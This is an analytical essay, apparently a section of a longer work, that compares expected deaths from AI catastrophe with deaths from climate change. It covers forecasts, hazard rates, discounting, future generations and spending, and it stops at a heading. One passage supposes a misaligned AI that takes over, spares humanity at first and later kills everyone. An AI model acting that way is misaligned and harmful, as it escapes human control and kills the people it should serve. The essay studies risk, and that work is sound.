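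The UN Population Division also revises its projections, and now expects 700 million fewer people in 2100 than it did a decade earlier. Small differences in fertility could change the figure much more. According to Nater (2024), in *UN population scenarios*, just under 7 billion people will be alive in 2100 if women have half a child fewer on average than the UN expects, and 14.4 billion if they have half a child more. Both scenarios assume that fertility changes immediately, which is unrealistic, but they show how sensitive the total is to fertility.

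Applying the same projected death rate to both populations greatly exaggerates the effect of fertility on deaths from heat. Carleton and colleagues' 73 additional deaths per 100,000 would give 5.1 million deaths a year in the smaller population and 10.5 million in the larger one. But everybody who will be over 75 in 2100 has been born already or will be very soon, so the two scenarios contain almost the same number of very old people. The additional billions in the larger population are mostly children and adults of working age, whom heat seldom kills. A correct calculation would use a lower death rate for the larger, younger population and a higher one for the smaller, older population, and the two totals would be much closer.

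Ageing matters more for heat deaths. Pew Research Center reports that the number of people aged 65 and over will rise from 857 million to 2.4 billion by 2100. These people will be vulnerable to heat regardless of future birth rates.

Fertility does affect deaths from climate change in two other ways. More births would mean more young children at risk from hunger, malaria and diarrhoea. More people would also use more energy. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) describes a scenario in which births decline faster and the world's population peaks at 8.9 billion as early as 2053. If lower demand for energy reduced emissions, the world would warm less, and fewer of the people already alive would die from the heat.

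Changes in population also affect estimates for the recent past. A study of the European summer of 2026 estimated 50,391 heat deaths. When the researchers repeated the calculation with the same temperatures but average populations and death rates from 2000 to 2019, the estimate fell to 45,492. The share due to climate change stayed at 65%. Shares are often more reliable than totals for this reason, but calculating expected deaths requires totals.

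### One person's risk

A total for the whole world says little about the danger to any particular person. A pseudonymous essay on an internet forum tried to work this out for its author, a 23-year-old man in Britain. He took the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when human-level AI will arrive and combined it with a 7.9% chance of catastrophe if it does, which came from Carlsmith's report. This gave him a 3.7% chance of dying because of AI within 30 years. British actuarial tables gave him a 5.3% chance of dying from anything else in that time. AI therefore accounted for:

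3.7 / (3.7 + 5.3) ≈ 41%

of his risk of dying young. No other single cause made up more than a quarter of the 5.3%, so he concluded that AI was the most likely thing to kill him before his mid-fifties.

The essay usefully points out that the case for worrying about AI does not depend on caring about distant generations, but its estimate of AI risk is much weaker than it looks. Carlsmith estimated the chance that humanity permanently loses power, which people could survive. The essay also assumes that medicine will not improve and that pandemics and nuclear war pose no significant risk. One reader objected to comparing a guess about something unprecedented with figures based on counted deaths. If the AI estimate could be ten times too high or too low, AI's share of the risk could be anywhere from 6% to 87%.

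The result also depends heavily on the author's age. Over a long enough period, his chance of dying from other causes approaches 100%, while the AI figure never rises above 7.9%. An 80-year-old who repeated the calculation would find that AI accounted for very little of their risk of death.

Age has an even stronger effect on the comparison with climate change. In the European cities studied in 2026, heat due to climate change killed about one in 171,000 people aged 20 to 44 during the summer, and about one in 400 of those aged 85 or over. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is a risk of about one in 20,000 a year for everyone. On these figures, AI is about eight times as dangerous as climate-related heat to the younger group, but heat is about 50 times as dangerous as AI to the older one. The summer of 2026 was probably Europe's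 deadliest, so heat will usually be less dangerous than this, but the order would still differ between the two age groups.

### Should lives saved be subtracted?

AI may also prevent deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports LEAP panel members' forecasts of deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which together killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. In June and July 2026, the median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from these diseases in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The difference, 1.15 million deaths a year, is more than four times WHO's estimate of annual deaths from climate change.

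If the difference grows steadily from zero in 2030, rapid progress prevents about 11.5 million deaths from the three diseases by 2050. In the same panel's forecasts, rapid progress also raises the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 from 1% to 5%. A catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity, so the additional four percentage points mean at least 33 million expected deaths. The lives saved would offset about a third of that minimum, and a much smaller share of the expected deaths if most catastrophes killed nearly everyone.

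Three diseases are only a small part of what AI might cure, so some people start from all deaths, about 64 million a year. They argue that if advanced AI could cut that number by 90%, each year without it would mean nearly 60 million preventable deaths. A 2% risk of extinction amounts to 166 million expected deaths, so a three-year delay would cause more deaths than that.

In this argument, a postponed death counts as a death prevented. The people whom AI cured would still die eventually, so the benefit depends on how much longer they would live. If each of them gained ten years, a year's delay would lose about 570 million life-years. A 2% risk of extinction means an expected loss of 6.6 billion life-years, so the delay would have to last almost 12 years, rather than three, to do as much harm. The experts on the panel also expect far less than a tenfold reduction. Many of them doubted that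 new treatments would make much difference soon, because people die of these diseases mainly in places with poverty and poor health care.

Bostrom makes the strongest case for counting the benefits, and he does it in years of life. He considers only people who are already alive, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise prove fatal. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average (1 / 0.0007). If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it lengthens the average life when:

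(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%.

The extraordinary result comes from the 1,400-year figure. The same formula would set the limit at 33% if superintelligence gave people only 20 more years, and at 20% if it gave them ten. The median LEAP expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 with rapid AI progress and 85 with slow progress. Most people alive today will be dead by then, so they would gain less than ten years, and the limit for them would be lower than 20%.

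Bostrom's model also assumes that every superintelligence that spares humanity brings these cures, but this assumption matters less than one might expect. Suppose people have only a 1% chance of living another 1,400 years and otherwise have a normal lifespan. They would then live another 53.6 years on average, and the acceptable risk would still be 25%. This result depends mostly on an unlikely but enormous benefit, much as the estimate of expected deaths from AI depends mostly on an unlikely disaster of enormous size. Readers who distrust the estimate of deaths because it relies on an extreme scenario have the same reason to distrust Bostrom's result.

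Bostrom also considers delaying superintelligence while safety research gradually lowers the risk. The best delay is usually a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and research makes slow progress. If the risk is extremely high and research achieves almost nothing, the best choice in his model is never to build superintelligence.

Critics have attacked the moral assumptions more than the arithmetic. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Another critic pointed out that, by the model's measure, it would be better to kill 97% of humanity if the remaining 3% could then live for many centuries. The model counts the average years of life, not how they are distributed, and 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people would otherwise average. Bostrom's more complicated versions reduce this problem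 by giving each additional year less value than the one before. He also writes, in a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that anyone choosing the best date would have to consider important factors he leaves out, the largest of which is people not yet born.

The best reply to all these arguments is that *gross* risk and *net* effect are useful for different decisions. The gross risk is the number of people AI may kill, and the net effect is that number minus the deaths AI prevents. Deciding whether to build superintelligence requires the net effect, just as a patient deciding on surgery has to consider the benefits as well as the danger. People working to make AI safer need the gross risk. If 2% of patients die on the operating table, lowering that rate is worthwhile even if the operation saves far more people than it kills.

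Taken literally, the general formula for expected deaths gives a net effect, because it subtracts the baseline in every scenario, including those in which AI goes well. The 830 million figure is gross, because it assumes that deaths stay the same in the other 90% of cases. If AI prevented 11.5 million deaths in those cases, the figure would fall by only about 10 million. The superforecasters' estimate implies 32 million deaths, so the same benefit would reduce it by about a third, though they expected rapid AI progress to make less difference to the three diseases than the experts did.

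### The same test for climate change

Most estimates of climate deaths are also gross figures. In Carleton and colleagues' high-emissions scenario, people become rich while burning large amounts of fossil fuel, and that wealth roughly halves the projected toll. But the baseline is equally rich, so the estimate leaves out this benefit of fossil fuels. Energy also runs hospitals, pumps clean water and makes fertiliser. A net figure for fossil fuels would subtract the deaths all this prevents, and it might well be negative for the past two centuries.

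Whether to credit a technology with the lives it will save depends on the alternatives. If solar and nuclear power can supply the same electricity as coal, the lives that electricity saves are not a benefit of coal. Likewise, if a specialised system that designs drugs could find the same cures as a superintelligence, those cures are not a reason to accept the risks of building a superintelligence.

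Fossil fuels also kill people through air pollution. The Lancet's figure of 2.5 million such deaths a year is ten times WHO's estimate of deaths from climate change. An estimate of how many lives the world would save by cutting emissions should include these deaths, even though warming doesn't cause them, because closing a coal-fired power station removes its smoke as well as its carbon dioxide. On these figures, comparing the value of climate policy and AI safety by counting only deaths from warming could leave out most of the lives that climate policy would save before 2050.

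The comparison is unfair if the analyst subtracts lives saved from the death toll of one danger but not the other. Bostrom counts future medicine as a benefit of AI, so comparing his result with the gross toll of warming would make AI look better than it should. Using a gross estimate for AI and a net estimate for fossil fuels would make AI look worse than it should.

### Deaths that belong to both

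AI uses a great deal of electricity, and much of the world's electricity comes from fossil fuels. At Bressler's rate of one death for every 4,434 tons of carbon dioxide, each 100 million tons emitted to power AI would cause about 22,600 deaths by 2100. On the 2.4 °C path, the number would be roughly half that. Soot and smoke from the same power stations would also kill other people sooner.

A projection of warming includes emissions from every source, so the climate total already includes the deaths from AI's carbon dioxide. These deaths can appear in both columns of a comparison, because both "deaths from AI" and "deaths from climate change" describe them correctly, but anyone who adds the columns has to count them only once. Deaths from the smoke belong only under AI.

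Sometimes a single death has two necessary causes. Suppose an AI system shuts down a city's electricity during a heatwave that would not have happened without climate change, and a woman dies because her air conditioning stops. Removing either cause would have saved her, so counting each hazard's deaths separately gives a total of two when only one person died. Erren and Morfeld warn that the shares of deaths attributed to separate causes need not add up to the true total. They recommend averaging each cause's contribution over the different orders in which the causes could be removed. In this example, removing the first cause saves the woman and removing the second saves no one else, whichever order is used, so each cause is assigned half a death on average.

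AI might also reduce deaths from climate change, for instance by helping engineers design cheaper batteries or better solar cells. Bressler's totals for the hotter and cooler outcomes differ by 74 million deaths, so if AI shifted one percentage point of probability from the hotter outcome to the cooler one, it would prevent 740,000 deaths in expectation. An analyst who wants AI's net effect can subtract these from the AI total. But many emissions scenarios already assume that clean technology will keep improving. If AI is one of the reasons for that improvement, the climate total already includes the benefit, and adding that total to AI's net total would count the benefit twice.

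Extinction would reduce climate deaths far more. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone in 2036 would lower Bressler's 83 million expected deaths from warming to about 75 million, because in a tenth of cases nobody would be alive to die from the heat.

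## How does the time horizon change the answer?

A longer time horizon always adds climate deaths, because warming keeps killing people, but it adds expected deaths from AI only if AI could still kill people in the added years. Two people who agree on every forecast can therefore rank the two dangers differently if one counts deaths until 2036 and the other until 2200.

### Ten years, 2050 and 2100

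Many people who fear AI expect a catastrophe within decades. Hubinger's 10% covers one decade, and in 2024 a Samotsvety forecaster cited Metaculus figures in which half of AI catastrophes happen before 2035. The timing depends largely on when AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists expected dates between 2027 and 2047 for AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. Climate deaths come later, and on Bressler's 4.1 °C path most occur towards the end of the century.

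In the Persuasion Tournament, the same people forecast the risk of human extinction from AI by 2030, 2050 and 2100, so their forecasts can be compared directly across dates. Hadshar gives the median for each date. The table compares these medians with climate deaths over the same periods, using WHO's rate of 250,000 a year up to 2050 and Bressler's two totals for 2100.

| Chance of extinction from AI | Period | Expected deaths from AI | Climate deaths | Larger |
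|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 10% | 2026–2036 | 830 million | 2.5 million | AI, 332× |
| Tournament experts, 0.02% | 2022–2030 | 1.7 million | 2 million | Climate, 1.2× |
| Tournament experts, 1.1% | 2022–2050 | 91 million | 7 million | AI, 13× |
| Tournament experts, 3% | 2022–2100 | 249 million | 9 to 83 million | AI, 3× to 28× |
| Superforecasters, 0.0001% | 2022–2030 | 8,300 | 2 million | Climate, 241× |
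| Superforecasters, 0.03% | 2022–2050 | 2.5 million | 7 million | Climate, 2.8× |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 2022–2100 | 32 million | 9 to 83 million | Depends on warming |

A short horizon makes AI look far worse on Hubinger's view and almost harmless on the superforecasters' view. The superforecasters place less than a tenth of the century's extinction risk before 2050, while the experts place more than a third in that period.

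The forecasts for 2030 date from 2022, and AI has advanced faster since then than either group expected. The LEAP panel's 2026 forecasts put more of the danger in the near future. Even with slow progress, the median expert's 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 means at least 8.3 million expected deaths, compared with about 6 million from climate change at WHO's rate. With rapid progress, expected deaths from AI already reach at least 8.3 million by 2030, compared with roughly one million from climate change.

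### A yearly danger or a single transition?

The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the risk is 10% over ten years and the same in each year, the hazard rate is:

1 − (1 − 0.10)^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%

If that rate continues for the 74 years to 2100, the total risk is:

1 − (1 − 0.0105)^74 ≈ 54%

At today's population, that is about 4.5 billion expected deaths. Hubinger's statement could also mean that all the danger comes from one transition in the next ten years, in which case the risk by 2100 is still 10%, or 830 million expected deaths.

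McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A *state risk*, such as an asteroid strike, accumulates for as long as people remain exposed to it. A *step risk* comes with a particular event and then passes. McAleese treats the first superintelligence as a step risk because it would either cause a catastrophe or do what people want and be powerful enough to prevent later catastrophes.

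That leaves out a superintelligence that doesn't kill everyone immediately but would remain dangerous after the transition. Growiec and Prettner describe a misaligned AI that takes over, spares humanity at first, and kills everyone after it learns something new or gains a new ability.

Comparisons between AI estimates also depend on whether the risk is constant each year or comes from a single transition. Ord gives a 10% risk over a century, and Hubinger gives the same figure for a decade. If the risk is constant, Hubinger's hazard rate is ten times Ord's, but if both refer to the same single transition and expect it soon, their estimates agree.

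Ord's estimate is closer to a step risk, since he multiplied the chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity by the chance that this goes badly. Tournament and panel forecasters gave a total probability for each date and did not have to assume any pattern, but their answers imply approximate hazard rates:

| Forecast | Up to 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.007% |
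| Tournament experts, extinction | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| LEAP experts, catastrophe with rapid progress | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The superforecasters' rate keeps rising, the tournament experts' rate peaks before 2050, and the LEAP experts' rate halves after 2050. Extending one decade's risk to the rest of the century would therefore misrepresent all three groups' forecasts.

A single transition with an uncertain date can produce a pattern of risk like the one in the experts' forecasts. The median LEAP expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, if that happens, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If AGI's arrival brought a single, immediate 10% risk of extinction, the total risk would be 2% by 2039, 4%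 by 2050, 6% by 2065 and 8% by 2100. It levels off as the remaining chance of a late arrival shrinks.

Economists have simplified the timing of risk in several ways. According to *'The AI Dilemma'*, a summary for non-economists, the economist Charles Jones added up AI's yearly risk in an earlier model and treated the total as a single, immediate risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones considers a risk spread over two decades. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a yearly danger that begins 15 years from now and then continues. When that danger is based on the superforecasters' answers, starting it next year instead makes essentially no difference to the model's results, because the yearly risk is so small.

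### After 2100

Most climate projections stop in 2100, but warming continues after that. If deaths stayed at Bressler's final rate of 4.6 million a year, the total on the 4.1 °C path would grow from 83 million in 2100 to 543 million in 2200. It would pass the tournament experts' 249 million expected deaths from AI around 2136 and Hubinger's 830 million around 2262.

With moderate emissions, another century of deaths at Carleton and colleagues' rate of 1.1 million a year would raise Bressler's lower total from 9 million to about 119 million. This is only an illustration, because by then the population will probably be shrinking and people may have adapted much better, but the world may also have warmed further.

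The AI total may grow after 2100 as well. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters and 23 experts estimated the chance of human extinction if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The median superforecaster gave 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, and the median expert gave 6% and 7%. The question covered extinction from any cause, but the answers suggest the experts expect most of the danger to pass within decades, while the superforecasters expect it to continue.

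If each group's original forecast for AI grew in the same proportion, expected deaths from AI by 2200 would be about 95 million under the superforecasters' forecast and 290 million under the experts'. Climate change on the 4.1 °C path would then cause more expected deaths than AI under either forecast. With moderate emissions, AI would still cause far more expected deaths than climate change under the experts' forecast, but slightly fewer under the superforecasters'.

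### Who is alive in 2080?

Nobody can die of heat in 2080 unless people are still alive in 2080. Epidemiologists call this a problem of *competing risks*. To correct for it, an analyst multiplies each year's climate deaths by the chance that humanity survives until then:

expected climate deaths = Σ (chance of surviving to year t) × (climate deaths in year t)

For a single 10% risk in 2036, this is the reduction from 83 million to about 75 million described earlier. It hardly affects the ranking, since the break-even probability of extinction on the 4.1 °C path falls only from 1% to 0.99%.

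The correction is larger if the hazard persists. At 1.05% a year, humanity has a 57% chance of reaching 2080. If the annual deaths in Bressler's estimate rise smoothly to their final level, the correction reduces the total from 83 million to about 45 million.

AI could change the number of deaths from climate change much more in futures where people survive. Growiec and Prettner argue that if AI automated all work, economic growth could approach 20% to 30% a year. At 20%, the economy would be about six times as large after ten years. Carleton and colleagues found that ordinary income growth cuts the projected death rate from warming by more than half. Much faster growth might cut it further if the poorest countries share in it.

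AI could also reduce deaths from disease. WHO projects that warming will cause 60,000 malaria deaths a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's disease forecasts differ by 70% between slow and rapid progress. If malaria deaths due to warming fell by that much, the toll would drop to about 18,000 a year.

AI could raise emissions by making the economy much larger, or lower them by making clean energy so cheap that people stop burning fuel. It would need to shift only 11 percentage points of probability from Bressler's hotter path to the cooler one to prevent as many expected deaths as the survival correction removes. An equal shift toward the hotter path would cancel that correction. If AI may be powerful enough to cause extinction, climate projections that assume an ordinary economy in 2080 are also doubtful.

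### Should later deaths count for less?

Economists usually give future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. This is *discounting*. At a rate of r per year, something that happens in n years has a weight of:

1 / (1 + r)^n

Discounting future deaths at 2% a year from 2026 gives a death in 2036 a weight of 0.82 and a death in 2090 a weight of 0.28. If the climate toll rises smoothly, Bressler's 83 million deaths come around 2085 on average and would count as about 26 million. A 10% probability of extinction from AI in 2036 would count as about 680 million deaths. The ratio of expected deaths from AI to those from climate change would rise from 10 to 26, and the break-even probability of extinction would fall from 1% to about 0.4%.

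Discounting raises climate change's expected deaths relative to AI's only if the AI deaths come later than the climate deaths. On the superforecasters' estimate, most of the deaths from each danger come after 2050. Climate change at 4.1 °C has 2.6 times as many expected deaths as AI without discounting and about twice as many with discounting.

One reason to discount future deaths is that nobody may be alive then to benefit from what people do now. The Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, discounted for this by assuming a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. That would lower the weight of a death in 2100 by only about 7%, so it cannot justify a discount rate of 2%. An analyst who has already multiplied each year's deaths by the chance that humanity survives until then would count the same risk twice by also discounting for extinction.

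Another argument is that money invested now could save more lives later. Thorstad cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets can save a life from malaria today. Invested at 2% above inflation until 2090, that money would grow to about $18,000 and might save more than three people. Someone who gives all lives equal weight would then seem to have a reason to keep postponing the spending. This is a reason to compare the costs of acting at different times, but it doesn't make a death in 2090 less bad. Saving a life may also cost more by then, and no later spending can reverse an extinction.

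Some people defend discounting by arguing that we owe more to those close to us, including our own children, than to distant strangers. This may justify some preference for people alive today, but a constant rate goes much further. At 2%, one death now counts as much as nearly 20,000 deaths five hundred years from now. A constant rate also discounts later harm to people who are already alive. The death of a child born this year would count less than a third as much if heat killed them in 2090 as if it killed them today, even before accounting for the years of life lost.

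It is better to count deaths without discounting, apply the survival correction separately, and discount money. Anyone who also wants to give less weight to later deaths can state the rate as a moral choice.

### People not yet born

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. A count of expected deaths should not include them, because people who never exist cannot die. But many philosophers who worry about extinction consider the loss of these generations far greater than the deaths.

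Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, examines a well-known calculation by Bostrom. Suppose a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lives for 100 years. The future then holds 10¹⁶ lives, or ten million billion. Cutting the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would preserve, in expectation:

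10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

A 10% chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 10¹⁵ future lives, more than a million times the 830 million deaths.

Once future lives count, the comparison depends almost entirely on how likely each danger is to cause extinction. Eighty-three million deaths from heat barely affect a total in the quadrillions. If all of Ord's existential catastrophes mean extinction, including future lives raises AI's total from about 9 times the climate total back to 100 times.

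Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that creating more happy lives is good, but objects to the mathematics. Bostrom's reduction applies to *cumulative risk*, the chance of extinction at any time in the next billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must stay below about two in a million. Many people who make the argument put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. A seemingly tiny reduction in cumulative risk therefore requires an enormous fall in the risk per century, and future generations, whom nobody today can control, would have to maintain it.

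The calculation also leaves out *background risk*. Preventing an AI catastrophe saves the distant future only if nothing else destroys humanity first. If the risk from all causes is 20% a century, humanity will survive only four more full centuries on average. In Bostrom's scenario, the expected number of future lives then falls from 10¹⁶ to 4 billion. At 1% a century, it is about 100 billion. So the higher the total risk, the less valuable it is to prevent any one danger, although people often cite high risks as the reason to act.

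Thorstad applies this to a proposed $250 billion programme to reduce biological risks by 1%. In one of the original estimates, the programme cost between $31 and $1,600 per life-year saved. If the background risk is 20% a century and the reduction lasts only for this century, the cost rises to between $60,000 and $3.1 million. Thorstad's benchmark for good global health programmes is about $100.

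The essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that the risk need not stay constant. AI may be a danger humanity faces only once, or no danger at all if superintelligence is impossible. A well-behaved superintelligence or settlements in space might also end most other risks. The essay gives such lasting safety a 5% to 10% chance. Even a 5% chance of 10¹⁶ lives gives an expected 500 trillion lives, more than 100,000 times Thorstad's 4 billion.

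Uncertainty about the yearly risk has a similar effect. At the Stern Review's rate of 0.1% a year, humanity has less than a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that rate is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible, the average chance of surviving that long is about 18%, and almost all of that chance comes from the lower rate.

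This reply defeats Thorstad's claim for anyone who gives lasting safety a real chance, but the result still depends on how large that chance is. When a reader asked why the essay chose 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, the answer was that the figure was a subjective judgment. Thorstad acknowledges that risk may soon fall and stay low, which philosophers call the *time of perils* hypothesis, but doubts that it will. Records of past centuries cannot show how likely the hypothesis is.

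Thorstad's remaining objection, about *population dynamics*, is that people may choose to have too few children to reach Bostrom's figure, which describes how many people Earth could support. If fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, demographers' projections imply that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. A 10% chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 2 to 3 billion future lives, in addition to the 830 million deaths. Including future generations would raise the total three- to fivefold instead of a millionfold.

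Smaller disasters would also matter more relative to extinction. Thorstad cites work suggesting that, with a shrinking population, wars and famines could reduce the number of future lives by between a hundredth and a tenth as much as extinction would, or even more. If climate change causes such famines, counting future generations may raise its estimated toll too.

Fertility might recover because groups with large families become a bigger share of the population, or because technology makes raising children easier. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling quickly in high-fertility groups too, and that washing machines and disposable nappies did not stop the decline. These are good reasons to expect a smaller population over the next century or two, but they are weak evidence about the next million years. Thorstad concedes that populations of digital minds, if they are possible, could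 grow much larger than human ones.

The case for preventing catastrophes doesn't require any of these numbers. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on prevention, and that the argument from future generations would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

### Halving the risk for a century

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), a study by economists at National Chung-Hsing University in Taiwan, includes future generations but gets a far smaller number than Bostrom. It estimates the benefit of halving all wholly or partly human-caused extinction risks from 2026 to 2125. For yearly risks between about 0.07% and 1.5%, a range based on published opinions, humanity would survive 35 to 49 years longer on average. With a constant population of 8.4 billion, that is 296 to 412 billion life-years,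 roughly as many as people alive today would lose in an immediate extinction.

The result changes little across a twentyfold range of risk because the study assumes a constant hazard rate. If the yearly risk is R, humanity can expect to survive for about 1/R years. Halving the risk for 100 years removes a total risk of about 50R, so the gain is:

50R × 1/R = 50 years

When the risk is higher, there is more danger to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel. At the highest risks, though, the gain drops to 35 years, because some of the catastrophes avoided in one year would happen a few years later anyway. Shortening the maximum future from 1.6 million years to 10,000 also made little difference to the gain in the economists' tests.

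The constant hazard is therefore the main reason the total is not astronomical, just as in Thorstad's calculation. If humanity faced only one dangerous transition, followed by lasting safety, halving the risk could bring a far larger gain. The study's discounting tests are less useful. Any discount rate above 0.0001% a year produced negative benefits at some levels of risk, a result the economists call unreasonable. They also give two incompatible ranges for the value of the same life-years, $1,315 to $1,831 trillion and $3,582 to $4,988 trillion.

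The study combines AI, climate change, engineered diseases and other dangers, so it does not rank them. In its model, each danger's share of the benefit is roughly its share of the yearly extinction risk. On Ord's estimates, halving the risk from AI would save about 100 times as many life-years as halving the risk from climate change. But the model counts only extinction, so it leaves out everyone who would die of heat or hunger while humanity survives.

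## What can the comparison tell someone who has to decide?

Expected deaths measure the size of a danger. Someone with money or working time to give also needs to know how many deaths their contribution would prevent. It can prevent more deaths from the smaller danger if that danger is easy to remove and the larger one is almost impossible to reduce.

### Size and cost

For a single event such as extinction, the formula is:

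deaths averted per dollar = (reduction in probability × deaths if the event happens) / cost

For a steady toll, such as deaths from heat, the top line is simply the number of deaths that the spending prevents.

The town below the old dam shows why comparing expected deaths isn't enough to decide where to spend money first. Suppose that strengthening the dam costs $5 million and lowers the chance that it breaks from 2% to 1.5%. A break would cause 3,600 excess deaths, so the work averts 18 deaths in expectation, at about $278,000 each. Suppose also that smoke from a kiln will kill 20 people, far fewer than the 72 expected deaths from the dam. If a $500,000 filter halves the kiln's toll, it averts ten deaths at $50,000 each, so the town should buy the filter first. Once the filter is installed, the next dollar may do more good at the dam.

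If cutting emissions costs $50 a ton, $1 billion keeps 20 million tons of carbon dioxide out of the air. At Bressler's rate for the 4.1 °C path, that prevents about 4,500 deaths by 2100. To prevent as many deaths, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to lower the probability of extinction by one in 1.8 million.

Bed nets are harder to match. At about $5,000 per life saved, $1 billion would save 200,000 people from malaria, if that much more could be spent on nets at the same cost per life. To save as many lives in expectation, $1 billion spent on reducing AI risk would have to lower the probability of extinction by one in 41,500.

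The total risk from AI matters here only because it limits how much risk anyone can remove. Even the skeptical group's 0.12% is more than 2,000 times the cut needed to match the climate spending. Nobody knows how much $1 billion would reduce the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10% but sees no way to lower it should spend the money elsewhere, while someone who puts it at 0.5% may have good reason to fund promising research that lacks money.

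### What economists have calculated

Jones asks how much a country should spend to reduce AI's extinction risk and starts from the $10 million that US agencies typically use as the value of preventing one death. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year.

Jones's baseline has a single 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of it, and spending one full year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. Future generations count for nothing. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

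| Change to the baseline | Best share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| A future population as large as today's also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions, including risks from zero to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, Jones's formula gives zero whenever the risk over the decade is below about 0.24%. In 2022 the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%, so a government that accepted both that forecast and Jones's other assumptions would spend nothing.

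That result depends on the assumption that spending does little to reduce the risk. If spending a whole year's GDP removes only half of the avoidable risk, the first few billion dollars hardly reduce it. But the first few billion might pay for unusually effective work.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, are much more hopeful about what spending can achieve. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates, they calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within a decade, some ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

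This would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting the benefit at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. With a more typical value per life, a lower discount rate and a cut of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more likely, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

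The argument is strong for pandemic prevention, which accounts for more than 90% of the costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise. They calculate that preventing pandemics about as bad as COVID-19 would by itself justify that spending. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion. Under the same cautious assumptions, this would be worth spending if it lowered the probability of an AI catastrophe by about one in 65,000. That is a modest requirement, but the whole package could be worth its cost even if the AI spending did not meet it.

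Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion is about 1.4% of one year's American GDP. In Jones's baseline, spending that much would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of the reduction Shulman and Thornley expect. The two analyses don't cover exactly the same dangers, but most of the difference comes from their guesses about how much spending lowers the risk, and neither guess is based on measured results.

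The answer also depends on whose lives are counted. Worldwide, a cut of 0.1 percentage points would save at least five million people in expectation, or one for every $80,000. That is an excellent price for a government that normally pays millions to save a life, but a donor could save lives for less by buying bed nets. The Biden administration included harm to foreigners when it estimated the damage from carbon dioxide. An agency that counted foreigners for climate change but only Americans for AI would make climate policy look better than it should.

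Growiec and Prettner ask how large a risk of immediate extinction people should accept in exchange for an AI-run economy that grows by 30% a year. Their preferred case gives 0.28%, but the answer depends almost entirely on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The acceptable risk rises to 45% if that value falls slowly enough that life can keep getting better without limit, and drops to about 0.001% if it falls somewhat faster than in the preferred case.

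Even on the assumption that favours AI most among these three, Growiec and Prettner find that people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because an economy growing by 30% a year becomes eight times as large within seven or eight years, so people would start out very poor but soon return to today's standard of living. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety, and cite an estimate that it spent about $50 million in 2020. The conclusion is plausible, but willingness to pay shows only what removing the danger would be worth, not whether more spending could remove it.

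### Risk aversion

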